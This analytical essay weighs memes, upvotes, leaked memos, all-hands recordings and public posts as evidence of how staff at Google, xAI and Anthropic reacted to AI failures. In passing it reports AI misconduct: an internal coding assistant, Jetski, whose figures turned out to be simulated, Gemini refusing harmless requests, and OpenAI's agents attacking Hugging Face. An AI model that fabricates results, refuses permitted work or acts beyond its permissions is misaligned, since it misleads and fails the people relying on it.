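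A reporter who had only the note would know that thousands of people had seen a warning. It took interviews to learn what the people who had worked on the reviews concluded after Google went ahead.

### What an upvote counts

Reporters often cite votes on a message to show that other people agreed with its author, but the figures they print do not all measure the same thing.

| Message | Reported response |
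|---|---|
| "Dear Sundar" meme about Bard and the layoffs, 2023 | "many" upvotes |
| "Please do not launch" note about Bard, 2023 | nearly 7,000 views |
| Meme predicting that new rules would kill Memegen, 2024 | more than 8,000 likes |
| xAI tutors' messages for and against Grok's posts, 2025 | dozens of emoji on each side |
| Meme about an AI tool that invented its figures, 2026 | more than 400 upvotes |

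Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023), again relaying CNBC, gives no vote count for the most famous of these messages beyond "many", which could mean 80 or 8,000.

A view shows only that somebody opened a message. An upvote is better evidence of sympathy. If each employee can vote once, 400 upvotes mean that at least 400 people liked something about the meme, which five quotations in a newspaper couldn't establish. But upvotes don't show what share of the workforce sympathises. Alphabet had about 180,000 employees at the end of 2023, so even the meme with more than 8,000 likes had the open support of under 5% of them. The rest may have disagreed, been indifferent or never seen it.

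Votes on Memegen also affect how many people see a meme, because popular memes rise to the top and unpopular ones sink. For example, suppose 5% of the people who see either of two memes vote for it. If one collects a few early votes and reaches 8,000 people, while the other has a slow first hour and reaches 400, they will end up with 400 and 20 upvotes. Someone who compared those totals would wrongly conclude that the first opinion was twenty times as popular as the second.

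Until Google changed the board in 2024, employees could also vote memes down. During arguments over the war in Gaza, they used this to bury posts they disagreed with, and the company's moderators called coordinated down-voting a "bullying tactic" in a memo that the Times saw. Employees could also down-vote posts in the week of Bard's launch. If enough of them had voted down a defence of Pichai, anyone looking through the top posts for something to send to CNBC would not have found it. There is no evidence that this happened, but the quoted memes don't rule it out.

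Google announced that it would remove the thumbs-down button and the popularity figures on colleagues' memes from its internal meme board, because employees had said that the votes made people feel bad and the board too competitive. Some employees suspected that the company wanted to make their mood harder to track in real time. 404 Media still reported upvotes in May 2026, so some form of count had survived. Without a count of downvotes, however, readers can't tell whether nearly everyone liked a meme with 400 upvotes or whether employees were divided over it.

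Emoji reactions on Slack are even harder to interpret. A thumbs-up can mean "I agree" or "I've read this", and a crying face under a resignation message may express sympathy for the person but no view about Grok. One person can add several different emoji to a message and react to as many messages as they like, so forty reactions may come from far fewer than forty people. Even if each side of the argument at xAI had 60 separate supporters, nearly nine in ten members of the channel would not have reacted to either side.

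### Satire as a way of speaking

Posts on Memegen, Google's internal meme board, are often caustic. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, praised it in a book with Jonathan Rosenberg for letting employees "have fun while commenting acerbically on the state of the company". In 2018, when the Times reported that Google had paid $90 million to Andy Rubin, an executive who had left after an accusation of sexual misconduct, one of the top memes showed a game-show winner in a shower of confetti with a caption about getting caught harassing a colleague. HotHardware mentions a burning dumpster with a Google logo among the Bard memes, which is close to ordinary for Memegen. An employee who posts such a meme may be furious, mildly annoyed, or just pleased with the picture.

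Satire can also bring out opinions that would otherwise stay hidden. Christopher Fong, a former Google manager, told the Times that people used Memegen to write what they were "thinking, but embarrassed or afraid to say". A joke is easier to disown than a complaint, so the board may draw out employees like those in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues who kept their concerns from their bosses. The format makes each complaint sound harsher than its writer may feel, but it also encourages more people to complain. A reader can't correct for one effect without guessing the size of the other.

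Comparing posts with the board's usual tone solves part of the problem. CNBC reported that Memegen, which was generally light-hearted, turned serious in the week of Bard's launch. If that is right, it is stronger evidence than the wording of any single meme, because employees who normally joke had stopped joking. But the comparison depends on somebody's impression of what was normal, and the Times described a board whose tone had been growing testier for years. The layoffs only weeks earlier may also have contributed to the change.

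### Complaint in an ordinary week

The 2026 report by 404 Media is the best available guide to the usual volume of complaints about AI on Memegen. One Google employee told Maiberg that colleagues posted dozens of new memes against AI every week, and put the total for the past year in the "high hundreds / thousands". Two dozen a week would make about 1,250 a year, which is consistent with the upper end of that range. Both estimates are one person's impression, and Maiberg could not confirm the total.

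The memes were about the tools Google's engineers use more than any public failure. In the one with over 400 upvotes, an employee asked Jetski, Google's internal coding assistant, where the figures in a report had come from, and Jetski replied that a secondary agent had simulated them. Another, with more than 160, showed an engineer generating huge code changes with AI as a dancing Barbie, and the colleagues who had to review them as a haunted Oppenheimer. On 19 May, when Google opened its annual I/O conference, someone edited a picture of the stage to announce "entirely new ways to slop", slang for low-quality AI output. That meme quickly passed 100 upvotes.

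According to the same employee, the number of such memes spikes "when there's product announcements, or model updates, or Jetski breaks down". This matters for the Bard story because it means mockery surges around launches even when nothing has gone embarrassingly wrong in public. Suppose (these figures are invented) that employees post 30 critical memes in an ordinary week, 90 in the week of a launch that goes smoothly, and 110 in the week of a launch that fails. The failure would seem to have produced 80 extra memes compared with the ordinary week, but only 20 compared with the smooth launch. Nobody has published any of these three numbers for February 2023.

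The 2026 figures can't simply stand in for them. In early 2023 most Google employees were not yet under pressure to use AI in their daily work, and much of the later mockery is about that pressure. By 2026 Pichai was telling the public that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. The report shows that employees now regularly post memes on Memegen expressing contempt for the company's AI, so a reporter looking for angry memes could have found some in any week of 2026.

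Google's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to "vigorously test and critique" its internal tools. If employees believe this, a board full of complaints is partly a sign that they feel safe, as the shouting was at Schein's Action Company. The spokesperson also called it critical to keep "humans in the loop". After publication, Google asked for a version of the comment without that line, according to an update that Willison (2026) quotes. Google's reason is unknown. An employee who saw both versions might well have learned more from the deletion than from the original comment.

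Two employees whom Maiberg interviewed gave more direct evidence of what they thought Google rewards. One described pressure to inflate estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. The other said that managers had cancelled a testing project and moved the employee to one about AI agents, because anything related to AI took priority. This employee also said they were now sending out their CV. They are only two people, and neither was describing a reaction to a failure. But both spoke first-hand about their work, and the second reported a specific management decision that upvotes on a picture of Barbie could not have revealed.

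### What whole threads and ordinary weeks would add

Leaked messages are good evidence for the second of the five claims. In them, some xAI tutors said they were embarrassed by the company's response to Grok's posts, others defended the posts, and some Google employees blamed Pichai for rushing Bard. The messages are weaker evidence for the first claim, that leaders said a particular thing, because the leaders' own posts and memos are more direct evidence.

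To judge whether a reaction was common at xAI, a researcher would need to know how many people opened the channel that week, how many different people wrote or reacted, and how many of them took each side. For Memegen, the researcher would need the number of employees who saw each meme, its upvotes and downvotes, and a random sample of memes from the same days to compare with the leaked ones. Even then, the result would describe only people who use the board. The two posts with the most likes in the Times article, one with more than 4,000 and one with more than 8,000, were both about how much employees valued Memegen, which suggests that its most enthusiastic voters are not typical employees.

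Complete, timestamped threads would help most in working out whether a leader's reaction caused employees' criticism. If tutors were already writing on Tuesday afternoon, before Musk had said anything, that xAI had lost its way, his joke can't have started the criticism. If they expressed disgust with Grok until the joke appeared, then turned against management within the hour, the joke becomes a much better explanation. For Bard, researchers could compare memes about Pichai from late January, after the layoffs but before the launch, with those from launch week. Posts from ordinary weeks and uneventful launches would show how much of the remaining criticism was routine.

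Google probably has records that would provide better evidence than this. Employees have long posted and voted on Memegen during all-hands meetings, while executives were still speaking. Fong described the result as an informal poll, and the Times reported that employees still did this under Pichai. With the times of the posts and a recording of the meeting, a researcher could track employees' mood on the board sentence by sentence as Pichai spoke, over minutes in which layoffs and share prices hardly change. To test the fifth claim, the researcher would need evidence from outside the board on whether the people who wrote those memes reviewed the next launch differently.

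## Leaked memos and recordings of company meetings

A leaked memo to staff, or a leaked recording of a meeting for a whole company or division, is good evidence for the first of the five claims, that leaders said a particular thing. Executives do most of the talking at these meetings, and outsiders seldom learn how employees interpreted what leaders said.

A small change to a leader's words can change what employees learn from them. In February 2024, after Gemini had drawn racially diverse soldiers of Nazi Germany, Sundar Pichai told Google's staff in a memo that some of the chatbot's responses were "completely unacceptable" and that "we got it wrong", which could refer to the model, the launch or both. *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, an NPR story on Michigan Public's site, opened by reporting instead that he had called the release of Gemini unacceptable.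 Employees who believed that might conclude that whoever approved the launch was in trouble.

### From full text to a company's own video

The table ranks the usual forms of this evidence by how reliably each shows what leaders tell their staff.

| Form | Example | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Full text or complete audio | Pichai's memo on Gemini, 2024 | What managers told their teams afterwards |
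| Excerpts from audio | Google's all-hands meetings, 2023 and 2024 | What came between the quoted sentences |
| Paraphrase by people who attended | Musk's address to staff of the coding company Cursor, 2026 | The exact words and the tone |
| Recording that the company releases | xAI's all-hands, 2026 | What the company cut and what the speakers held back |

Pichai's memo is the best documented of these. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) printed the full text, and Google confirmed it was genuine. The Verge also printed it, according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini's 'unacceptable' errors and 'at scale' fixes*.

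A reporter may have audio of the whole meeting, but readers get perhaps a dozen sentences from it, and each retelling cuts more. At Google's all-hands in March 2023, an employee commented that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". CNBC had the audio, and Elias (2023) reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* that Pichai, the chief executive, said he disagreed with the premise, laughed, and then conceded that the employee was right about the need to stay focused on users. Mollman (2023) relayed the exchange for Fortune in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees it's 'a collaborative A.I. service'* but left out the laugh and the concession, so anyone who read only that version would think Pichai was curter than he was in the meeting.

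Attendees' paraphrases lose the speaker's exact wording, but they are still useful evidence. Although five employees' accounts can't establish what a thousand colleagues think, they are fairly good evidence of what a speaker told all thousand at once, because each of the five heard it and hundreds of others could contradict a false account.

A video published by the company has the speakers' exact words, often at greater length than any leak, so it can be the best source for checking a quotation. It comes last here because the speakers may have been addressing the public all along.

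### "Bard is not search"

On 2 March 2023, Google held its first companywide meeting since employees criticized the Bard launch. Executives answered questions from Dory, an internal forum where employees post questions and vote for them.

One employee wrote that chatbots like Bard were good at sounding human but not at keeping to facts, and asked why Google thought their first big use should be search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." He described it as a creative companion but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search, and said the company had built a "Search It" feature for them. Liz Reid, then a vice president of engineering for search, agreed that Bard was "really separate from search".

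A month earlier, Google had announced that it would bring its newest AI into its products, "starting with Search". Several employees told CNBC's Elias that the executives' inconsistent answers had left staff more confused. This evidence of how staff reacted came from interviews. From the audio alone, CNBC would have had to guess how people took the answers.

Another employee wrote that the first public demonstration had been "demoralizing" and had sent the share price into a nosedive, and asked Pichai for his candid thoughts on what went wrong. Pichai passed the question to Krawczyk, who said that Bard had not launched, that Google was still testing it and that there was a lot of excitement in the industry. Pichai added that it was "an intense time". In Elias's account, neither explained how the telescope error got through or who should have caught it.

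Some staff may have thought it decent of Pichai not to blame a colleague in front of the whole company, while others may have decided that asking for candour at an all-hands was pointless. A recording of his answer is equally consistent with both reactions.

### What a vote on a question records

Only the questions at such a meeting record staff opinion, and the votes on them give some idea of how widely employees share an interest in them. The meeting took place less than two months after the layoffs, and Elias reports that most of the top-rated questions concerned Google's priorities for Bard. Each Dory vote goes to a single question, whereas a vote for the "Dear Sundar" meme could be about the launch, the layoffs or both. The Dory votes therefore suggest that employees' interest in Bard was more than leftover anger about jobs. They don't prove that Bard bothered employees more than the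 layoffs did, since employees may already have asked about the layoffs at an earlier meeting.

Employees vote for questions they want answered, so an engineer who thought the launch had gone well might still have voted to hear Pichai explain the share price. Elias also gives no vote counts.

Employees wrote the Dory questions from March 2023 before Krawczyk answered, so the questions can't show how employees took Krawczyk's reply. They show only what employees thought of the launch and of anything leaders had already said about it. The questions at the next meeting might show how employees took the reply, especially if someone asked the same thing again more sharply.

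Hard questions are not unusual at Google, though. Fortune (2023) reported that employees challenged executives about the quality of search results at another all-hands in June 2023. They did so after a protest on Reddit, unrelated to a failed AI launch, had made many useful conversations private. To find out whether a failure changed how employees question leaders, a researcher would need the questions and votes from perhaps a year of meetings. A rise in the share of votes going to questions that challenge a leader after Bard's launch would be a measurable staff reaction. If such questions became rare after leaders had dodged a few, employees may have learned not to bother asking, or they may have moved on to another subject.

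### Pichai's memo about Gemini

Pichai sent the Gemini memo on Tuesday 27 February 2024, four days after Google publicly explained the failure. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, wrote in that explanation that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

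In the memo, Pichai wrote less about the cause than about what would happen next. He promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes", along with better tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and unspecified technical recommendations. The memo can't show whether Google later carried these out.

Pichai named nobody as responsible. He praised the teams that had been "working around the clock" on repairs, and urged staff to build on Google's other recent AI announcements, which he said had been well received. A member of a safety review team could have welcomed the promise about launches. Someone on the Gemini team, a year after the layoffs, might have read "structural changes" as a reorganisation. Pichai did not mention any employee who had warned about the pictures or ask staff to speak up next time, so people who had kept a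 doubt to themselves could not have learned from the memo whether raising it would have helped or hurt them.

NPR also reported that Pichai pledged to relaunch the tool in the coming weeks. The memo text Semafor printed contains no such pledge. NPR may have taken it from another Google statement, but a reader without the full memo would have assumed Pichai made the pledge to his staff.

### Reid on AI Overviews

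By the spring of 2024, about fourteen months after Reid and Krawczyk assured staff that Bard was separate from search, Reid was running search and Google had launched AI Overviews. Reid spoke at an all-hands meeting in June, after the summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. CNBC again obtained audio, and EMEA Tribune (2024) reposted its report.

Reid told staff that Google shouldn't "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". She said the company should take risks "thoughtfully" and act with urgency. It should test extensively, accept that testing would not find everything, and respond to the problems it missed. She also said that many of the worst examples online were fake and that people had made templates for producing them. She thanked the teams that had worked on the corrections and asked employees to report problems of any size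 through an internal link.

A Google spokesperson told CNBC that the "vast majority" of results were accurate, and that the company had found a policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. That ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because a summary can be false without breaking a content policy. It also presumably counts each query once, however many people type it. If AI Overviews had appeared on 700 million different queries (an invented number), up to about 100 could have produced violations, and any of those could have reached a large audience. Google made more than a dozen technical improvements after the episode, which suggests that its engineers had found more to fix than the ratio implies.

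Employees could have understood Reid in at least two ways, the first being that they had permission to ship faulty products. She spoke of urgency and risk, and an engineer with a launch date might conclude that a known flaw no longer justified a delay. CNBC's report was closer to this reading, describing Google as more willing to accept mistakes than before. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had said that the company needed to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation.

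Employees may instead have learned that they could report faults without fear. Reid discussed embarrassing errors in front of the whole company without blaming any employee, and she thanked the people who fixed them. Someone who had noticed a dangerous answer and kept quiet might decide it was safe to report it.

The recording doesn't show which of these lessons employees took, because Reid had finished speaking before anyone could act on what she said. Many may well have taken both and concluded that they should launch first and report problems afterwards. Reporting a bug in a product that is already running delays nothing, whereas objecting to a launch might delay it by months. In the published excerpts, Reid clearly invited bug reports but did not discuss objections to launches, a difference that the reviewers whose warning had failed to stop Bard's release would probably have noticed.

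Records from after the meeting could help show which reading is right. If more reports came in through Reid's link and engineers who delayed a launch kept their standing, that would support the second reading. Evidence that managers began to allow flaws they used to block would support the first.

The press coverage may have influenced what employees learned. Goodwin's *Head of Google Search* summarised the talk under a headline about AI mistakes not preventing progress. The summary began with the remark about holding back features, ended with "Please file them", and left out the thanks. An employee who missed the meeting and read the summary would have got a harsher version than colleagues who attended.

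### Musk on video

xAI held an all-hands on the evening of 10 February 2026, in the week that two of its co-founders left, as Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported. The New York Times heard the meeting, and Conger and Mac (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon*, published an account of it. The next day xAI posted a 45-minute video on X. BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, suggests that the Times report may have prompted the release.

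Readers can check the reporting against the video. In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), an AI-produced transcript of a copy of the video, Musk compares xAI to a growing embryo and says that "naturally" some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He then thanks those who have left for "getting us this far". Conger and Mac quote the remark with "actually" in place of "naturally" and omit the thanks. BusinessGhana has Musk describing the exits as layoffs, a word he doesn't use in that passage. Employees' understanding of why colleagues left might depend on which version they read or heard. The transcript is also imperfect, and seems to render one engineer's name as Mro, Macro and Micro.

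Conger and Mac called the talk "hourlong", so xAI may have cut part of it, such as questions from staff. But "hourlong" could be a round figure, and the copy used for the transcript lasts 49 minutes even though its uploader claims to have removed silences. For at least the first twenty minutes, Musk and the team leaders present and nobody in the audience asks a question.

Several of the presenters seem to be talking to people outside the company. An engineer recruiting for the coding team says "if you're out there and you're excited about coding". This makes it more likely that xAI meant to publish the video all along, regardless of what the Times had printed. Another presenter calls the work "a grind" but praises the absence of "organizational overhead" and of any need to write documents. That presenter was trying to attract recruits at a meeting that Musk was leading, so the remarks are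 better evidence of what xAI wanted to be known for than of how its engineers work, including how they handle safety checks.

The team behind Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, boasted of 6 billion images in the previous 30 days and told viewers that they could edit any image in the X app by pressing on it. That winter, users had been undressing real people in photographs by using Grok to edit them. The team didn't mention this, and Musk then repeated that xAI generated more images and videos than everyone else combined. Schein thought that staff learn from what leaders measure and pay attention to, and staff watching would have seen Musk pay attention to volume. Still, a company facing regulators has good reason to keep the subject out of a public video, so the omission doesn't show that nobody discussed it at work.

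### Musk off video

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Musk joined a video meeting with Cursor's staff the same day. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, noted that the account came from five unnamed insiders. *马斯克坦承Grok落后，收购Cursor只为追赶AI对手*, a Chinese summary by 董, says that more than a thousand people attended and that Musk named Anthropic as the leader.

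The Information paraphrased the line about losing. Pearl's headline put part of it in quotation marks, and 董 printed it as a direct quotation from Musk, using a Chinese word that can mean "failure" as well as "losing". The phrase is therefore unreliable evidence of how harshly Musk judged his engineers.

The substance is easier to believe because Musk had already posted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around". In November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat 'Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete'* (2026) relayed a similar leak.

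A few days before the Cursor meeting, Musk spoke to all of SpaceX's staff, and the company published the video. *马斯克最新SpaceX讲话全文* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) translates the whole speech into Chinese. Musk says that SpaceX must win at AI, calls its training cluster the most powerful in the world and promises better versions of Grok within weeks, but he doesn't say that Grok is behind. He also says that humans will eventually be unable to control AI. According to the insiders, he told Cursor's staff the same thing, which is some evidence that they reported him correctly, unless they had also watched the SpaceX video.

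The private speech may not show what Musk really thought. He had just spent $60 billion on Cursor, and telling its employees that he badly needed them could both explain the price and flatter them. The failure he described was commercial, and neither Pearl's summary nor 董's reports him mentioning Grok's antisemitic posts or its sexualised images. Neither summary includes any reaction from the audience. According to Pearl, Cursor staff greeted the news of the purchase with rocket emoji in June, two months before the speech.

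### Speaking with a leak in mind

Google's leaders had good reason to expect that outsiders would hear what they told staff. At the March 2023 meeting, Pichai said Google had announced Bard early because "things could leak" once outside testers had it, and CNBC soon obtained audio of his explanation. The US Justice Department later used Elias's article as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google. Executives who know that their answers may be read out in court will be slow to tell staff what went wrong with a launch.

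Musk also has to consider investors. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and in the August speech he told staff that he now tries to hold an all-hands after each quarter's earnings call because that is basically the only time he may discuss such matters. The shares rose by as much as 11% that day on news of the meeting and a satellite launch (박, 2026, *머스크 "스페이스X·그록 성장 확신…모든 직원, AI의 부모 될 것"*).

Leaders who expect a leak tend to say what is safe to say publicly. Pichai would probably have called Gemini's responses unacceptable whether he planned to overhaul Google's launches or only wanted the bad press to end, so the word is weak evidence of his intentions. His list of promised changes is more useful because outsiders could hold him to them once the list was public.

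Reid's remark about not holding back features is more informative than Pichai's phrase because it was bound to make an awkward headline so soon after Google's AI Overviews told people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. She made it anyway, which suggests that Google's management wanted employees to hear it, though it may also have pleased investors who worried that Google was too slow.

Employees know that their leaders expect leaks, so they may discount what they hear at an all-hands and give more weight to what their own manager tells a small group the next morning. If a manager at Google told a team to forget about the bug link and launch on Thursday, the team might have learned more from that than from anything Reid said on stage, and CNBC's recording would not have included it.

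## Public posts by people who still work at the company

Outsiders don't need a leak to read what employees post about their company on X under their own names. They can see the exact words and when they were posted, which a Slack screenshot or a few sentences from an all-hands may not show. But employees write these posts knowing that their managers can read them too, as can recruits, investors and rivals.

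Those readers give employees a reason to praise their leaders, sincerely or not, and a strong reason not to criticise them. For example, an engineer might be, as far as an outsider can tell, equally likely to approve or disapprove of how the chief executive handled a failure. The probabilities in the first two columns of figures are invented.

| What the engineer does | Chance if they approve | Chance if they disapprove | Resulting chance that they disapprove |
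|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praise | 4% | 3% | 43% |
| Posts criticism | 0.01% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Posts neither | 95.99% | 96.5% | 50.1% |

Public praise barely changes the odds that this engineer approves, while public criticism means the engineer almost certainly disapproves. A critical post is much weaker evidence about what colleagues think. At a company with 1,000 such engineers, each deciding independently whether to post, the chance of at least one critical post is 92% if half of them disapprove, and still 66% if only a fifth do.

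### Babuschkin and the new hire from OpenAI

In February 2025, after X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt that protected Musk and Trump, xAI's co-founder and engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, explained the instruction in several posts on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as writing that an employee who came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin added that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, that Musk had played no part, and that "the system is working as it should".

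Babuschkin helped run xAI, so these posts are a leader's reaction as well as an employee's public statement. They are good evidence of what he wanted staff and outsiders to hear, but weaker evidence of how the instruction got into the prompt, because a co-founder had reason to clear Musk whether or not Musk was involved.

According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which complicates the story of a newcomer acting alone. eWeek also quotes him as writing, "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes." A colleague who saw only Fortune's headline about blaming a former OpenAI employee would have got a harsher impression than one who saw his posts on X.

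A recent hire might have learned to ask before changing the prompt, or that a previous job at OpenAI could count against them. A reviewer might have noticed that Babuschkin publicly faulted the author of the change more than the people who let it through. The phrase "xAI's culture" is also vague. It could mean asking first, or Musk's stated aim of a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, in which case the censorship itself was the offence. An engineer who thought it meant asking first might conclude that the same instruction would have been fine with permission.

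Babuschkin said that the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". This may be the most revealing detail about what the employee had learned before the failure. If Babuschkin was right, the employee believed that shielding Musk from criticism was useful. But Babuschkin was describing another person's motive, and he had reason to prefer an innocent one.

It is hard to tell whether colleagues learned anything lasting from his posts. VentureBeat quotes Benjamin De Kraker asking whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, but he had left xAI earlier that month. In May, another employee got around code review and Grok began talking about "white genocide". xAI then added checks to its review process and measures against unauthorised changes to the prompt, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. If the lesson of February was to ask first, at least one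 person with access had not learned it or chose to ignore it. Other engineers may have become more careful, since asking permission doesn't make the news. A log of prompt changes and their approvals from before and after February would show whether they did.

### De Kraker's ranking

De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, posted his own ranking of AI models for coding on 8 February 2025. He placed three OpenAI models roughly tied at the top and "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)" next. Four days later he announced that he had resigned because xAI had told him to delete the post or "face being fired". Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025) quotes both posts.

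xAI's side is available only through De Kraker. By his account, the company objected that he had acknowledged the existence of Grok 3, which it treated as confidential. He replied that xAI's blog and Musk had already mentioned the model in public, and he suspected that the company was annoyed he hadn't guessed a higher place for it. xAI released Grok 3 the following week. A company that close to a launch might not want an employee predicting that its product would come fourth, even if the product was no secret.

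Musk answered the resignation post with "That's weird". Colleagues could have taken this as a sign that an overzealous manager had acted without his knowledge, or as indifference. An employee considering a post the next week would probably have cared more about the ultimatum. AI Scroll's *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Have Left as Internal Exposures Reveal Grok's Crisis* adds that someone had earlier told De Kraker "never do that again" after he posted suggestions for improving Grok. The site is a weak source, though, and this too seems to be De Kraker's own account.

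The ranking was not a reaction to a failure, but De Kraker's exit affects how to interpret what xAI staff did when Babuschkin blamed the new hire less than two weeks later. Anyone who believed xAI would fire a colleague over a list of coding models had good reason not to contradict a co-founder in public.

### Google employees and the Gemini pictures

Public criticism of Gemini's pictures by named, current Google employees is hard to find. According to Fortune (2024), the post that set off the wave of criticism came from a former Google engineer, who wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. The engineer no longer had a manager at Google to worry about, and the post isn't evidence of what people still at the company thought.

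Current employees made the news during the row over Gemini's pictures, but for things they had said long before. Fox Business' *Google Gemini backlash exposes comments from employees* collected old posts and videos that had resurfaced. In one, a Gemini worker called Joe Biden's 2020 election victory a "beautiful day" for anyone who wasn't selfish. That comment can't be a reaction to the pictures or to Pichai's memo about them, and one worker's old post doesn't reveal much about the workforce's politics.

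The resurfaced posts may have taught Google employees, though, that strangers might search through years of their posts when a product failed. The same week, Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, described Pichai's memo under a headline much harsher than the memo's text. A Gemini engineer who thought the leaders had handled everything well might still have decided not to discuss it on X that week.

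### Agreement or pressure at Anthropic

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) quotes a September post by Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe," Hubinger wrote, quoting *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the rate at which AI models gain new capabilities. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), one of Amodei's two main concerns was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so he was reacting partly to a competitor's failure.

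Hubinger's sentence is consistent with several motives. He may have agreed with Amodei, or found it convenient to appear to. He may also have wanted to hold Amodei to the commitment, because a chief executive finds it harder to drop one that senior staff have repeated in public.

The order of events helps a little, because Hubinger can't have been echoing an essay that Amodei hadn't yet published. Amodei published it on 12 September. Three days earlier, Hubinger had replied to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Hubinger called Coxon "correct", put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

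However, Hubinger could have been echoing an older company position, which would make his reply less daring than it looks. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) points out that Anthropic had acknowledged in March 2023 that nobody knew how to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. Even so, "no plan" was an awkward thing for the head of alignment to tell future investors two months before Anthropic went public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, treats the reply as an honest description of the work by the person responsible for it, which seems fair. The reply is strong evidence of what Hubinger believed about the risk, but much weaker evidence of what he thought of Amodei, since he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best".

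Retellings made the post sound starker. The Rundown AI reports that Hubinger considered today's models low risk and was worried about later ones, which the short quotations omit. The summary at the top of paddo's article also changed the forecast from "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens it by about six years.

Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the words "broadly accurate" to Benton, while paddo attributes them to both and concludes that "the building" had confirmed Coxon's story. Three safety researchers are a small part of the company, and they may not have spoken independently. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people copy those who went first. paddo prefers the term "preference cascade", in which people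 reveal an opinion they already held because others have made it safer to do so. The posts would look the same in either case. Messages that the three wrote to colleagues before Coxon resigned would help distinguish between the two.

### 1,171 signatures

A much larger group, 1,171 people from AI companies, had signed a public statement in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic engineers who signed were therefore joining their boss, and some may have found it more awkward to refuse than to sign. Nobody can calculate what share of the workforce signed without knowing how many employees had the chance.

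ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the statement, which a person could sign while thinking that the current speed was fine. News reports also tied the statement to OpenAI's security incident, but the statement doesn't mention the incident, and its stated reason is the prospect of automated AI research. The 76 personal comments are more useful because their authors chose their own words. For example, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", a call that isn't in the statement.

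Pressure is easiest to recognise when an employee asks for something the leaders have ruled out. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei's essay, as paddo notes, rejects a halt to training. A current researcher who publicly urged Amodei to accept Coxon's ban would clearly be pressing him. The sentence by Hubinger that Mills quotes contains no demand. In the same article, unnamed employees at frontier AI companies complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, a charge that is easier to make anonymously.

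### Silence

The day after Coxon resigned, Hopkins (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that "Nobody at Anthropic denied it", and presented this as a reason for alarm. But most employees post nothing about most controversies. In the invented example, an engineer's silence raised the chance of disapproval only from 50% to 50.1%. Anthropic's staff may have agreed with Coxon, or thought him wrong but not wanted to argue with a former colleague in front of a hundred million viewers, and some probably hadn't opened X that day. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, which is not an admission of irresponsibility.

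According to paddo, earlier safety resignations were met with silence from inside the companies. Hopkins's reasoning would imply that the staff agreed with those resignations too, but a defender of the companies could just as easily claim that the silence showed nobody took the warnings seriously.

An employee's silence is more informative when they used to comment regularly. If an engineer had commented publicly on each of a company's last five failures and stopped the week the chief executive mocked a critic, the mockery would be a plausible cause, but so would a new job or advice from a lawyer.

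### Deleted posts

De Kraker's case became public because he refused to delete his ranking. If he had complied, outsiders would probably never have heard of the demand. Nobody knows how many employees at xAI or elsewhere have quietly agreed to similar requests.

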